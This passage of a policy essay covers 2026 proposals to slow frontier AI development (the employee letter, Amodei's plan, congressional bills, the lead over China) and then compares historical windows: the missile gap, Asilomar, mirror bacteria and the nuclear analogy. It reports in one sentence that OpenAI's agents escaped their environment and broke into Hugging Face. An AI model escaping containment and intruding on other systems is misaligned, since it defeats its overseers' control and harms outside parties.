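On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", explaining that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. Unlike the 2023 pause letter, this letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads it as a request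 to prepare for later coordination.

Officials had already shown they could hold models back. The suspension they imposed on Anthropic lasted several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another model after they examined it, Fortune (2026) reported. Then OpenAI's agents escaped from their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused parts of its model development. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

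On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He wanted companies to admit outside evaluators, and he wanted democratic governments and industry to regulate the pace together. He also wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed. This was a change for Musk, because he and Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly lobbied in May against a draft order for 90-day government reviews before release (AI Central, *Free to Build*, 2026). President Trump dismissed Amodei's call two days after it was made and described the idea that AI would destroy the world as a "hoax" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

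On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the call into an outline for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives its main terms, which would apply only to frontier companies:

- Companies would assess risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block their training, internal use or release.
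- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
- A much more capable model could not help develop later frontier models for a first period of 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- An agency could stop models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei did not propose any levels.

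The waiting period would directly limit how fast the loop could run. If each generation had to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build the next, at most about four to six generations a year could build on one another, however fast the research became, though each step could still be very large. Anthropic's recent internal models finished training a month or two apart, so the wait would often keep a model from contributing to its immediate successor. How often this happened would depend on what the law meant by "much more capable".

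Anthropic has adopted a weaker version for itself. Since November, its new frontier models have had to wait 14 days (Parekh, 2026, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). The company also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei describes these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

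### What each proposal would bind

Three major proposals are before Congress, which Transformer compared on 4 December in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. But in June, the sponsors of an earlier draft wanted a three-year ban on state regulation of AI development. The table compares these proposals with the others.

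| Proposal | What it would bind | Who could enforce it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee letter, July | Nobody | Nobody | No date |
| Anthropic's own measures | Anthropic | Anthropic, which can drop them | In force |
| Amodei's November plan | Frontier companies | A federal agency | After Congress writes and passes a law |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Frontier developers, but with no binding federal safety standards | New Commerce regulator | After passage |
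| MONITOR Act | Advanced models, which would need approval before release | New Commerce regulator | After passage |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | AI companies, which would host government evaluators and be liable for models' unintended actions against third parties | New Commerce regulator, which could require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Mostly 18 months after passage |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Six countries and ten companies, by promise only | Nobody | No deadlines |
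| UN Secretary-General's call, 23 November | Nobody until countries agree | An independent body they would have to create | Goal of one year |

The bills face a difficult vote. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November's elections. A bill normally needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, which Wiblin thinks is achievable. Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even with every Democrat in favour, supporters would need about 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to override a veto. Wiblin suggests starting with measures popular in both parties, such as protecting models from theft, or attaching rules to spending bills Congress has to pass. Four in five Americans want the government to keep safety rules even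 if they slow development.

In the Paris Call, France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wants all countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He cannot compel them, and his term ends on 31 December, so a successor will have to pursue the goal.

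### Capture and sincerity

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that established companies want rules that suit them and keep competitors out. Trump complained in September of nearly the opposite, that strong regulation would drive these companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Amodei's plan exempts smaller companies, which weakens Sacks's charge because a start-up would face no new duties. But a company about to reach the frontier would have to pay for evaluators and lawyers just as it began to compete, and the existing leaders would know the regulators best. Congress could reduce the risk of capture by letting people with no stake in the industry set the thresholds. It would also have to restrain the regulator, and critics complain that Amodei wrote little about how to do that.

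Other critics think that Anthropic is insincere or that its conduct undermines what it says. On 18 November, just before the company's shares went on sale, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company" because it warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

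Good evidence supports the charge that Anthropic is racing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's October prospectus as making self-improvement its core business plan and warning that it would lose to rivals without it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic pushes others to race by racing itself, even if its example also makes them somewhat more careful. The six-week delay and the 14-day wait came after the prospectus and are more than Mowshowitz expected the company to do alone. But they are small compared with a doubling of pace, since six weeks is about an eighth of a year.

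Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think the plan is too weak and want to ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Amodei rejects stopping as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build such AI first, as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

### How much of a lead there is to lose

Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A 60- to 90-day wait would use up between a sixth and a half of that lead if it stopped all American progress while China's continued. The real loss would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working during the wait, but it would recur with each new generation of models.

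Chinese laboratories have far less compute with which to catch up. Epoch AI, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), compared one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Chinese site has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

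This matters especially for self-improvement, because a laboratory needs compute both for its experiments and for the AI models that run them. A Chinese laboratory is therefore unlikely to pull far ahead during a pause of two or three months. However, Epoch AI compared two sites rather than two countries, and a Chinese company can combine several sites or rent foreign ones. That is why Amodei wants limits on remote access as well as on chip exports. The comparison supports short pauses backed by export controls, but it supports a pause of a year or more much less strongly, since DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's best public model in 2025 with modest compute.

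Theft could erase the lead faster than any waiting period would. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing the parameters of American models. According to a Financial Times report cited in Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below the third of the research institute RAND's five security levels. That protects them against ordinary attackers but not against state espionage. A thief would still need chips to run a stolen model on a large scale. But if theft is possible, building a stronger model before securing it also helps China, so the fear of losing to China is partly a reason to delay.

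### The weaknesses that two laboratories kept to themselves

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said that finding such weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, but that publishing the methods could have helped attackers before people had replaced the old systems. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are withholding the methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography by several years, to the first half of 2027.

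Secrecy of this kind is easier to arrange than it was in 1939, when Joliot-Curie's refusal was enough to end Szilard's plan. Only two companies are known to have the results, both had reasons to keep quiet, and a government was ready to coordinate them. But two laboratories reached the findings independently within months, so a third may well too. Secrecy gives time to switch to newer American standards, which do not share the weaknesses.

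The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptographic research, but the companies' statement suggested they were continuing, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Opponents of a general AI slowdown make much the same argument. It is stronger for cryptography, where defenders can use the findings, than for self-improving AI, against which no tested defence exists.

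### The conditions in December 2026

Lasting stakes are the least certain of the four hinge conditions. If the loop keeps accelerating, events over a few months could determine who controls very powerful systems, or whether anyone does. If research gets harder as fast as AI speeds it up, governments will have years to correct their mistakes. METR's evidence somewhat favours the first possibility, but it covers one company over about a year, and outsiders cannot examine most of it.

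The outcome is still open. The window would close when a model can develop a better successor without people, which Amodei says current AI cannot do. There is no agreed test for this, and it could happen out of public view with an unreleased model. Extrapolating from Anthropic's data, the writer Benjamin Todd projects that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research would be close to fully automated by the end of that year. His projection extends a short trend a long way, but if it is even roughly right, most of the SAFE AI Act would start too late, since a law passed in January 2027 would mostly take effect in July 2028.

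The knowledge exists but is unevenly shared. A few people at Anthropic and METR have seen the strongest evidence, while Congress has seen only the public version. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the rest.

Access depends on the decision in question. The heads of the laboratories can delay their own models at any time, and Anthropic has done so for six weeks. None of them can bind the others, and the president, who could, opposes binding rules. Even so, AI companies met the government in the first week of December to discuss coordinated control of AI, according to ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*.

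## What made the windows visible or invisible

The table compares the eight cases. Where a case had several windows, the conditions describe the most disputed one unless the entry says otherwise.

| Case | Lasting stakes | Still open | Someone knew | Access to power | What closed the window | Used or missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-reaction secrecy, 1939–1940 | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Partly | Second French paper, 22 April 1939 | Missed in 1939; secrecy adopted in 1940 |
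| Race with Germany, 1939–1945 | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, by 1943 | No | First atomic test, 16 July 1945 | Missed; Truman used a later window on 10 August 1945 |
| International control, 1944–1946 | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Stalin's crash programme, August 1945 | Missed in 1944; the plans of 1946 probably came too late |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–1952 | Yes | Uncertain | Yes | No | American test, 1 November 1952 | Missed |
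| Test bans, NPT and MIRVs, 1954–1972 | Yes | Doubtful for MIRVs | Yes | Yes | For MIRVs, the end of American flight tests, summer 1970 | Partial test ban (1963) and NPT (1968) used; MIRV ban missed |
| AI before governments took notice, 2012–2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | OpenAI's founding, December 2015 | Missed |
| First attempts to govern frontier AI, 2022–2025 | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes | Newsom's veto, 29 September 2024 | Used by California's legislature, without success |
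| AI that speeds up its own development, 2026 | Uncertain | Yes | Unevenly | Partly | Nothing yet | Undecided |

Which event closed a window is sometimes a matter of judgement. The essay *you need to know about the baruch plan*, posted on the forum LessWrong, dates the end of the chance for international control to the first Soviet test in August 1949. But Stalin had ordered a crash programme four years earlier, and it is hard to see which later proposal would have stopped him.

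In every case somebody understood the choice while it was still open. From Collingridge's dilemma, we would expect people to understand it only after the chance to act had gone. But this column is weaker evidence than it looks, because when nobody sees a window, nobody writes a memorandum about it, and historians have little to find. The clause of the Treaty of Rome that sent national cases to the European Court of Justice is a rare exception, because its effects were large enough for scholars to trace back to it.

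### Secrecy and forecasts

Secrecy did the most damage when it kept knowledge from people in the same government. The idea of a mutual pledge against the hydrogen bomb stayed in a secret annex in 1949, and secrecy kept people from challenging Groves's forecast of a long American monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude from the 1940s that secrecy is likely to be important, and perhaps harmful, in governing powerful technologies.

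Openness did not guarantee attention, however. OpenAI published its scaling laws in January 2020, but most governments took little notice of language models until ChatGPT appeared nearly three years later. Secrecy also did not keep Nixon from understanding MIRVs. Secrecy explains the hydrogen bomb case well but most of the AI cases badly, although it became more relevant to AI in 2026, when Anthropic removed the strongest evidence from METR's report.

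Good forecasts often existed too. Bush and Conant's forecast of 1944 was far better than Groves's, but Truman relied on Groves. Experts also made bad forecasts. The British committee of 1941 badly underestimated the cost of a bomb, and Musk overestimated DeepMind's speed in 2016. A leader cannot know in advance which forecast will turn out best, but can ask whether anyone independent has been able to check the reasoning, and nobody independent had been able to check Groves's.

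### Unchecked races and late harm

Groves's belief in a German bomb is the best evidence for the view that imaginary races drive dangerous technologies. But the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme was real, and so was Google's lead in AI in 2015. Past misjudgements are a reason to check whether a rival is racing, but not to assume that it isn't. Even when the race is real, the rival might agree to stop, though nobody asked the Soviet Union in 1950 whether it would.

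Visible harm helped most in 1963, when governments could still stop the tests that were causing it. It came too late to prevent the hydrogen bomb, since the fallout disaster of March 1954 followed the first full-scale test by 16 months. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* notes that the world had seen atomic bombs destroy cities before governments tried to control them, and that future technologies may give no such warning. Yet horror at Hiroshima did not produce international control, because control, unlike the atmospheric test ban, required Stalin to admit inspectors and give up a weapon he wanted.

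### Routes from expert to leader

The scientists who opposed using the bomb in 1945 had no reliable way to reach Truman, who never saw Szilard's petition. Reaching the right people could make a large difference, as Mark Oliphant's 1941 visit to the United States showed.

But a meeting with the leader was often not enough. Bohr saw both Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944, and neither acted on his advice. Zaidi and Dafoe think technical experts can play a critical role but need political skill. Bohr is a good example of that need, because he warned both leaders but offered no mechanism that either could adopt. Gerard Smith held office and had a concrete plan in 1969, but Nixon turned him down. Political skill could hardly have helped Smith, because Nixon understood the proposal and did not want it.

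### Three kinds of failure

People often describe missed windows as failures of foresight, which runs together three different problems.

In some cases nobody knew a window was open. The physicists who adopted secrecy in 1940 did not foresee that much of it would become permanent. Research can reduce this kind of ignorance, but only if somebody thinks to ask.

In other cases, the people who saw the window were not the people who could act on it. Fermi and Rabi saw the case for a mutual pledge in 1949, and Bush saw the case for a test ban in 1952, but neither argument reached Truman in a form he had to answer. METR's 2026 findings are a partial example, since Congress has seen only the public version. Disclosure and better channels to decision-makers can solve this problem.

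Sometimes the right people knew but preferred not to act. Nixon and Kissinger had warnings about Soviet MIRVs but wanted the American lead anyway. OpenAI's founders discussed an independent check on themselves in 2015 but put more effort into catching up with Google. More information would have changed little in either case. A remedy has to change what the decision maker gains or loses, as public alarm about fallout did for Kennedy.

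It can be hard to tell ignorance from unwillingness afterwards, because people who chose not to act have a motive to say they did not know. Kissinger's regret over MIRVs in 1974 is an example. Better evidence comes from what leaders did when they could easily have learned more. Nixon forbade Smith even to ask the Soviet delegation about MIRVs, which suggests he did not want the answer. Truman's case is mixed, because nobody explained the mutual pledge to him, but he also cut Lilienthal short and did not read the analysis.

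### Why false alarms are harder to find

All eight cases are famous, which distorts any lesson drawn from them, because people rarely write books about warnings that came to nothing. Famous cases can suggest how often somebody gave a warning before a real hinge, but a decision maker needs to know what share of warnings turn out to be right.

Experts can recognize most real hinges and still be wrong in most of their warnings. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 candidate moments are real hinges, and experts raise the alarm at 80% of the real ones and 20% of the others. They give 40 correct warnings and 190 false ones, so only about 17% of their warnings are right. Someone who studied only famous hinges would find the 80% success rate but miss the 190 false warnings.

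The eight cases include some false alarms, such as the fear of a German bomb after 1942 and the fear of GPT-2 in 2019. Another came in the mid-1950s, when American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range bombers. The Soviet Union had about 30 of one leading type in 1956 and built only 93 of them in all, while the United States expanded its fleet to more than 2,500.

### The missile gap, 1957–1961

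In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent, and in October it launched the first satellite, Sputnik. That December, according to the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs in service by some point between mid-1960 and mid-1961. They soon lowered this figure, but not nearly enough. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history, compare the forecast of February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have:

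| Date | Actual launchers | Forecast by the agencies | Forecast by the air force, in dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The agencies' figure for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. Sometime in 1958, Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs and wait for a better model. The first model was enormous, could not hold its fuel for long and needed elaborate support. American analysts could detect the continuing test flights but not the decision to limit deployment.

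The analysts did have a clue to the size of the missile force. Roland Inlow, who led a CIA team working on missiles, estimated that a force of 500 would need up to 500,000 construction workers. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and could not confirm any outside the test range. The analysts held that this did not prove an absence of missiles, because spy planes had not covered much of the country. They were right, but finding nothing was still evidence of a smaller programme. Suppose a large programme had an 80% chance of leaving signs they would notice, and a tiny one a 10% chance. Finding nothing should then have multiplied the odds in favour of the tiny programme by 4.5.

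The forecasts also confused what the Soviet Union could do with what it was likely to do. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* traces most of the misperception to this confusion. Until January 1960 the Defense Department told Congress how many missiles the Soviet Union could deploy, and people compared those figures with the number the United States planned to deploy.

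Unlike Groves, the CIA made a serious effort to find out, although it started late. Early in 1960 Inlow estimated that the equivalent of at most 10 to 12 full-time analysts had been working on ICBM deployment. The air force didn't share its list of suspected sites until an interagency committee demanded it. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane that was due to photograph two important missile sites, and the flights over Soviet territory ended. The first satellite photographs came in August. In 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the Americans and the British, told them the gap was a hoax. That September the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still somewhat high.

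British analysts had made better ICBM estimates from much the same raw intelligence, so the American error was avoidable with the evidence available. But the British did poorly on shorter-range missiles, which suggests that their assumptions happened to suit only the ICBM problem.

High estimates of Soviet missile numbers suited the air force, which wanted more missiles, and Kennedy, who used the supposed missile gap against the Republicans in his 1960 campaign. Khrushchev encouraged the overestimates by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, said in the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the air force had misread the data without meaning to mislead anyone.

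The National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment* argues that spying had shown there was no missile gap, but the government could not admit this without revealing its methods. This exaggerates what the government knew in 1960. Day writes in *Of myths and missiles* that definitive proof came only from a satellite mission in late 1961, although the first photographs had already reduced the uncertainty.

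The error had lasting effects. In March 1961 Kennedy's *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* (1961) proposed raising deliveries of Polaris missile submarines from 5 to 12 a year and doubling production capacity for Minuteman, a new land-based ICBM. Kennedy described the extra capacity as insurance the country might never need. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Kahan and Long, 1972), the administration kept the programme after the gap had disappeared, as a hedge against a future Soviet build-up. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers and 656 more on submarines, according to McNamara's speech *Mutual Deterrence* (1967). He conceded in it that with better information about Soviet plans the country would not have needed so large an arsenal.

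Kahan and Long also argue that the growing American lead was Khrushchev's main reason for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962, because shorter-range missiles there were a quick and cheap substitute for the ICBMs he lacked. If so, the mistaken American belief in a Soviet advantage helped cause the crisis. But the intelligence error was only part of the cause, since the Americans kept building after September 1961, when they had nearly correct figures.

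Many people also wrongly concluded from the missile gap that American officials always exaggerate. Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, tested this on 51 long-range predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers that secretaries of defense made between 1962 and 1971. The middle of the predicted range was above the true number only twice, and the top of the range only nine times. For ICBMs, the middle prediction averaged 67% of the actual number. Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist, was arguing against critics of military spending, but his count is hard to dismiss. He thought that public embarrassment over the missile gap had encouraged a swing to the opposite extreme. Someone who had studied only the missile gap would have expected the next error to be another overestimate.

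### The recombinant DNA pause

Fear of the missile gap made a government build faster. A different alarm, in biology, made scientists stop.

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow this recombinant DNA in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a relative of bacteria that live in the human gut. He put the experiment off because colleagues feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

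The letter also called for an international meeting, which took place on 24–27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*). The participants agreed that most work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk, partly by using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They kept a few experiments off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder, turned these principles into rules for the research it paid for.

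Szilard had asked for similar restraint in 1939, but his effort failed because of a single refusal. Berg had several advantages. His co-signers included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the most practical method and were themselves stopping the work they asked others to stop, whereas Szilard was an outsider even at Columbia. The pause of 1974 was also narrow and would probably end with the planned meeting. Since everyone stopped at once, nobody lost a claim to be first. No government believed that these experiments would decide a war. Few laboratories could yet do the work, and public funders could have cut off most of those that refused to pause.

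People showed less restraint when they had more to gain. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier before the NIH had certified it. They later destroyed the material.

The agenda was narrow too. *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) gives the meeting's purpose as reviewing scientific progress and discussing potential biohazards. The organisers left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people, although weapons had been among the early concerns, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*. Leaving these subjects out made agreement easier, but it was a serious omission. During the 1970s the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly because it assumed the United States would cheat on the 1972 treaty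 banning them. Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, so this was another race that one side imagined. Safety rules for laboratories could not have stopped the Soviet programme.

The public had no vote at Asilomar either. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents reviewed it.

Asilomar may itself have been a response to a false alarm. The feared epidemics never came, and the NIH began to relax its rules within a few years. Some people therefore call the process alarmist, while others call it a success of self-regulation. Both views are defensible, because the risk was uncertain in 1974 and the pause lasted only about seven months. Its success is weaker evidence than it seems for restraint at a real hinge, where stopping may mean giving up much more. But it shows that the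 harm from a false alarm depends on the response, since the mistaken pause delayed some experiments, whereas a mistaken race left the United States with hundreds of extra missiles.

### Mirror bacteria

On 12 December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life*, a warning in the journal *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life uses mostly one form of each. Its proteins, for example, consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every such molecule. Immune systems and the viruses that kill bacteria often recognise microbes by the shape of their molecules, so both might fail to stop it. In the worst case, it could spread largely unchecked through people, animals and plants.

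Nobody could yet make such an organism, and the group thought the ability was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try unless strong new evidence showed it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for the attempt.

As in 1974, the people asking for restraint included some who would have done the work. Adamala had been trying to build a mirror cell and gave up. The group considered accidents and also deliberate misuse, which Asilomar had left out. They argued that safeguards built into the organism might not be enough, since somebody could remove them. They also acted much earlier than Berg's group, which stopped experiments that laboratories were ready to do. Nobody in 2024 had to give up a result within reach. But the new request has no end date, so it has to hold for decades rather than months.

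The follow-up in 2025 was mostly meetings and recommendations. Scientists discussed mirror life in February at a conference marking Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, and again in Paris and Manchester later that year. UNESCO's bioethics committee issued a nonbinding recommendation for a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror organisms.

Nearly everyone in the debate over mirror biology can agree not to make a mirror cell while that step is far away. It is harder to decide where to stop before then, because laboratories have good reasons to take the earlier steps. Mirror molecules could serve as long-lasting drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery that builds proteins in cells, could make such molecules more cheaply, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. Researchers disagree about whether to restrict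 it, whereas Berg's group could name the experiments to postpone and settle the details at a meeting within months.

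## How far the nuclear lessons carry over to AI and later technologies

Biologists who worry about mirror bacteria can use the Asilomar conference as a precedent, while people who worry about AI more often turn to the atomic bomb. There are enough publications comparing AI with the bomb to fill a review.

### What researchers use the analogy for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English, then followed up their references. Hatz included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or institutions, but left out those that engaged too little with the nuclear side, made no recommendations, or recommended only that existing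 treaties cover AI weapons.

The 43 works cover security strategy, international institutions, domestic safety rules and the early years of nuclear technology. Those on domestic safety rules are the most optimistic. One of their proposals comes from reactor regulation, where an operator must show in advance that certain risks are below a set limit.

Much of this research does not depend on AI being like a bomb. Hatz found that researchers borrow terms such as "deterrence" and "stability" from nuclear strategy, which help them say exactly how a contest over AI would differ from the Cold War. They also look to nuclear history for mistakes to avoid. Many discuss an AI version of the IAEA, and most conclude that nobody could simply copy the IAEA. They also use the plans of 1946 as evidence that serious people once considered giving up a monopoly on a powerful technology, which makes similar ideas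 for AI easier to discuss.

The researchers admit that history cannot be rerun with one choice changed, and that the nuclear age is a single case. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore recommend studying how decision makers responded to information along the way, instead of treating the final outcome as the main evidence. Hatz's selection of 43 works probably leaves out critics who find the comparison useless, since they are unlikely to draw recommendations from it. So the works show how people use the analogy, but they are a poor guide to how often it misleads them. A precedent can also make a drastic proposal respectable without making it more likely to succeed.

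### The differences, checked against 2026

In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe noted, among other differences, that companies were developing AI, while governments had built the bomb. This changes what a government can offer in negotiations. In 1946 the United States could propose handing over its atomic plants because it owned them. A president who wanted to hand over frontier AI would first have to buy it from companies or compel them to give it up. That is still true, although American officials held back two companies' models in 2026. A company can also show some restraint without a treaty, as Anthropic did when it postponed training its next model, but it cannot bind its competitors.

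The list also described AI as much more open than nuclear technology, but that difference has partly reversed. The leading laboratories now have stronger models than the ones they release, Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report, and two companies are withholding cryptographic weaknesses they found. In the 1940s, secrecy kept officials from checking each other's claims, and that experience is therefore more relevant to AI now than it was in 2021.

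Civilian use has grown since then, and more than a billion people now use AI. Few people handled enriched uranium, so strict controls on it inconvenienced hardly anyone. Comparable controls on AI would affect much of the economy, which is why most proposals target only the largest training runs or the most capable models. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, disputes that nuclear technology had a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses, which critics often say AI lacks. Röhrlich points out that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disagreements about where the line lay. Governments had to negotiate it, and they could try to do the same for AI.

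Experts still dispute how dangerous AI is. There is more evidence than in 2021, including the cyberattacks that hackers carried out with Claude in 2025, but nothing comparable to the destruction of a city. Many people infer that governments will not act on AI until it causes a disaster like Hiroshima. Even then, an agreement might take much longer than people expect. Röhrlich thinks it is too simple to say that the shock of 1945 convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several leading figures thought they could not prevent it, and the IAEA was not founded until 1957.

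Verification was harder for AI than for nuclear weapons in 2021 and still is, though outsiders can assess AI hardware much better than progress in the models. Large data centres are easy to find, and Epoch AI could estimate how the capacity of a Chinese site compared with that of an American one. By contrast, METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate how fast the company's models were improving. Even so, chips are harder to trace than uranium because they are not radioactive. Trained models pose a separate problem, since anyone who steals one can copy it.

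The last difference may matter most. Once a country has enough warheads to retaliate after any attack, another warhead adds little to its security. This helped the superpowers agree to cut their arsenals in the 1990s. Zaidi and Dafoe saw no such point of diminishing returns for AI, and nobody has found one since. If a better model always gives an advantage, even a country with an excellent model has a reason to keep developing better ones.

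### Keeping AI within a small club

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the most successful precedent, and *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) adapts it into a design called NPT+. Under NPT+, a few major powers would keep the most powerful AI to themselves, agree on norms for using it, and share its economic benefits with everyone else.

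Such a club needs less intrusive checks than a ban, because following goods across borders is easier than watching what happens inside a rival's laboratories. Its members also lose less if somebody cheats, because the tenth country to get a powerful weapon changes the balance of power much less than the first.

But the club does not stop its own members from racing. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that NPT+ is enough only if risks level off as AI improves, so that members no longer gain by cutting corners on safety. The evidence that AI is speeding up its own development makes it harder to assume that risks will level off.

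Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject non-proliferation as a model for governing AI. Even one crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position, so there is an obvious line to keep other countries from crossing. AI has no such line, because a slightly better model is only slightly more useful. They also argue that AI lacks an input as easy to withhold as uranium or plutonium. Smugglers have taken advanced chips into China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Horowitz and Kahn would rather strengthen existing bodies that set standards, such as those for aviation and medicines.

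This is a convincing argument against trying to keep AI from other countries for good. It is a weaker argument against trying to delay them, since Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can do that, and a few months may be valuable if laboratories use them to make models safer. They also accept that superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything, might give its first owner a lasting advantage, which would make it a threshold worth trying to keep other countries from reaching.

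American chip controls resemble the Western embargo on selling advanced technology to the Soviet bloc more than they resemble the NPT. The NPT worked because Washington and Moscow both had nuclear weapons and both wanted to keep other countries from getting them. The chip controls are meant to keep China, the other leading power, behind, so China has no reason to help enforce them.

### An international monopoly

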